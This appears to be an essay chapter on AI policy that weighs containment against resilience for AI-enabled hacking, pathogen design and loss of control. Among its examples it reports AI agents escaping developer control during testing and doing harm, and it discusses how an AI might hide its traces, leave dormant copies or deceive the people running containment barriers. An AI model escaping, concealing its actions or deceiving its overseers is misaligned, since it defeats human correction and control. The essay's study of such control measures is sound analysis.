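In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests was six to seven months behind the frontier, or roughly level with the frontier of March or April. The two organisations use different tests, so the comparison is approximate, but defenders seem to have had a buffer of around six months before an open-weight model had similar abilities.

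A sensible plan for those months might have looked like this. It draws on suggestions from Toner, who says she is not a cybersecurity expert, and from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Time | What defenders could do | What would hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Use the new model to search common software for flaws, and list every machine connected to the internet | Few organisations have access to the model, and many don't know what they run |
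| June–July | Fix the worst flaws and install the fixes within days | Each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was |
| August–September | Attack their own networks as a test, and disconnect equipment that nobody can repair | Hospitals and factories can't easily stop their machines |
| By October | Practise restoring systems from backups, and plan for attacks on many organisations at once | The work costs money and has no visible benefit if no attack comes |

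Anthropic covered part of the first step by giving selected organisations early access to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies are the least prepared. They want these organisations to have AI-assisted testing, and they want "bug bounties", payments to people who report flaws, to cover much more than technology companies' products.

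The next buffer has already begun. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. If open-weight models follow with the same lag, one could break into Zero Energy by June or July 2027.

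Toner's buffer is supposed to start with a forecast made before the capability exists, but here the forecast came late. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised even AISI.

### Whether cyber defence can keep up

A new ability can help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an encouraging precedent in fuzzers, programs that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they mainly became tools for defenders, who know their own systems best and can test them from the inside.

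But a fuzzer only finds a flaw. Someone still has to work out how to exploit it and then move through the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did all of this by itself. At $168 an attempt, $1 million would pay for about 5,950 attempts. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. Criminals using a closed model would have to get past its safeguards, but they could remove the safeguards from a model they had downloaded.

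A company can run the same attack on itself for the same price, before a criminal does. But it has to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a network has 50 such flaws and the company has a 95% chance of finding each, its chance of finding them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With a 99% chance of finding each, that rises to only 61%.

Mathematical proofs could avoid this problem for some kinds of flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* how Claude had written proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program one random input after another to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a set size, in this case 64 megabytes.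 The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs to verify software libraries, or about 1.5 million lines per library, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Such work used to be very slow, and verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything. A separate program can check each step of the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude.

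Anderljung and Hazell suggested in 2023 that defenders could eventually become invulnerable if flawless code was possible. The new proofs are a real but narrow step in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specific ways into the libraries, on a mathematical model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V chip. Most servers use other chips. More importantly, a program that never crashes can still let in someone with a stolen password, and an administrator can still give the wrong person access.

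Defenders will also need to catch intruders who get in. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it. This would provide the active defence that Zero Energy lacked. False alarms are a problem, since a monitor that wrongly flags one event in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms a day on a network with ten million daily events. Another AI could sort through them, but if it could also shut systems down, its mistakes could cause some of the disruption an attacker wanted.

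Defenders of browsers, operating systems and large cloud services have a good chance of keeping up with attackers, because a few skilled teams can fix software that billions of people use. The prospects seem much worse for a hospital with old equipment and two computer technicians. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result, but they still need money to replace old equipment.

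### Whether biological defence can keep up

Attackers might have a much bigger advantage in biology than in software, because nobody can update the human immune system the way a company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight. But biological attacks are harder in one respect, since an attacker who learns from an AI model how to make a pathogen still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences at these steps, where they would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

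Their main example is screening DNA orders. Some companies make custom DNA from a written sequence and mail it to researchers. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Biden-era US rules required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that did this. A law covering all sellers would be much stronger, because terrorists probably wouldn't have federal funding and so wouldn't be covered by those rules.

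AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that such designs could get past commercial screening software. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. If an attacker sent an order to ten sellers that each missed 3% independently, the chance that at least one would fill it would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the first refusal led to a police visit, the chance would stay close to 3%. Sellers therefore need to refuse suspicious orders and also report them to each other and to the authorities.

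Disease surveillance helps if screening fails. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and may notice an outbreak before doctors do. If cases double every four days, detecting the outbreak 16 days earlier means responding when it is one-sixteenth the size. Stopping it may still require a new vaccine. Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and in 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of 100 days. At the same rate of growth, 100 days allows 25 doublings, enough for one case to become 33 million if nothing slowed the disease.

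Protection that works against an unknown disease is especially valuable. Toner suggests stockpiling masks and other protective equipment, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. These measures would also reduce the harm from natural pandemics, so governments could support them even if they disagree about AI.

This buffer may already have ended. In February 2025, writing about a research tool, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known pathogens. Toner argued later that year that the buffer had therefore begun for those pathogens. If open-weight models followed with the usual delay, they reached a similar level around the end of 2025, although some developers may have removed the relevant biology from their training data.

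Biological defence seems unlikely to keep up with attack once a pathogen has been released, at least until protective equipment and broad vaccines are much more widely available. Its prospects are better before a release, but DNA screening and tracking dangerous materials are themselves controls at choke points. In biology, advocates of resilience still want to limit who can obtain a dangerous capability, though they would restrict physical supplies instead of software.

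### Harms that society cannot absorb

Advocates of containment reply that resilience works only if society survives. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody could restore a civilisation after an engineered pandemic that killed most people. They argue that even a small chance of such a harm is too much, because society would have no later chance to apply what it learned.

Critics of resilience also argue that a misaligned AI system is a different problem from a human attacker. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer apply. Toner partly agrees. She applies the idea of adaptation buffers only to misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against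 machines more capable than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people cannot estimate the chance of such an outcome the way an insurer estimates the chance of a fire, so such estimates are a poor basis for drastic policy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures would make things much worse. They also hold that many limits on an AI system are outside it. A system that improved its own design would still need a bank's permission to move money or a laboratory's permission to order a virus.

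The escape of OpenAI's agents in July undermined that last claim. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 guide placed the risk in deployment, but these agents did harm during a test, before they were deployed for customers, and the outside limits failed to hold them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

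They still read the year's incidents as mainly a security story. Known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in their view, and OpenAI failed to use them. But they disagree with security experts who think that 30-year-old methods are enough, because more capable agents will require better ones. They would spend the next dollar on control, meaning limits on what agents can do and ways to watch them, before alignment. The essay recommends several measures:

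- Policymakers should make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.
- Researchers need funding to find better ways of controlling more capable agents.
- Developers should turn the methods that researchers already have into tools that engineers can use.
- Standards for how AI companies are run should ensure that staff adopt those tools.

They describe such standards as a key way to "pace the frontier", which brings them closer to Amodei than one might expect. They are closer still to Suleyman, who also puts control before alignment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what else governments should do and who should have powerful models.

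Narayanan and Kapoor find some reassurance in the incidents. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so society had time to react. This is fair evidence that warnings can come early, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and would leave out an agent that hid its traces well.

Their measures also depend on a developer or operator who wants to keep control, and someone running a downloaded model may not. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) therefore tries to extend resilience to systems that nobody controls. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and wants to strengthen infrastructure so that fewer cases are impossible. For example, autonomous machines could have hardware that requires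 cryptographic approval, and people could keep a physical means of shutting down power stations.

He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes, for accidents such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. If a system deliberately resists, authorities would first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. He also wants countries to protect food and medicine supplies against such a shutdown, because leaders are more likely to order one in time if they know that the population can cope.

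The circuit breakers are a cheap and sensible precaution. The other measures are harder to rely on, because turning off the power could kill many people, and a contained system might leave dormant copies on other machines. Engineers also can't test their barriers against a system more intelligent than any that exists. Gruetzemacher hopes to use physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome, but people build and operate the barriers, and an intelligent system could try to deceive or persuade those people.

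### When restricting a capability is justified

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide between restriction and resilience one capability at a time. They divide any misuse into stages. Someone obtains the means, uses them and causes harm, and society then responds. Measures at the later stages are usually more precise because people know more by then about what the user was trying to do. Restricting the capability itself is more likely to be justified when:

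- measures at the later stages don't work well enough
- the possible harm is very large
- the restriction can target misuse without greatly affecting ordinary use

They also express the trade-off as the product of two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use. A restriction does more good than harm if the product is greater than 1.

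Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for AI to write an email comes from a fraudster, that each fraud costs its victim $10,000 on average, and that each honest email is worth $5 to its writer. The value ratio, which compares the harm from fraud with the benefit from honest use, is (1/10,000) × (10,000/5), or 0.2. A ban on AI-written emails affects both groups equally, so it has a targetedness ratio of 1 and destroys five times as much value as it saves. To save more than it destroys, a filter would have to be more than five times as likely to stop a fraudulent email as an honest one. That is difficult because a fraudulent email can look just like ordinary marketing. An early OpenAI detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A fraud filter with the same accuracy would save only $0.58 for every $1 of value it destroyed.

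Suppose that one request in ten million to a biology model comes from a terrorist, who would do an average of $1 trillion of damage, and that each legitimate request is worth $1,000. The ratio of expected damage to legitimate value is then 100, so even a complete ban would be justified. If only one request in ten billion comes from a terrorist, the ratio is 0.1 and a ban is a mistake. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates have weak foundations, but that is equally true of estimates low enough to justify doing nothing.

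This uncertainty matters less when a restriction is well targeted. If a measure stopped 90% of terrorist requests and only 0.09% of legitimate ones, its targetedness ratio would be 1,000, and it would be worthwhile on either figure. The best restrictions for biology are therefore narrow. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, the program had generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules on an old laptop, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an online service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need those results.

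Their three conditions lead to different conclusions for the capabilities discussed here. The ratings are judgements, and the one for hacking could change as models improve.

| Capability | Do later defences fall short? | Is the possible harm very large? | Is a targeted restriction available? | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fraudulent emails | No | No | No | Filter emails and prosecute fraud |
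| Hacking networks | For poorly defended organisations | Yes | For some months, through early access for defenders | Delay wide release and use the time for repairs |
| Designing pathogens and toxins | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights | Restrict these abilities for as long as possible, and screen orders |
| Agents acting outside their developer's control | Unknown for very capable systems | Yes | Yes, on the developer's own machines | Require control measures before testing and release |

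Pathogen design is the hardest case for advocates of resilience. Two of the three conditions for restriction are clearly met, and the third fails once somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects a conflict over this, because security officials find the spread of such abilities intolerable and many other people find the likely restrictions almost as bad. A narrow rule would at least reduce the conflict. Governments could leave most open-weight models alone but require developers to test for this one ability and remove the relevant data if a model has it. The rule would work only if Chinese developers followed it too, so even this small restriction would need the kind of agreement between Washington and Beijing that resilience was supposed to make less necessary.
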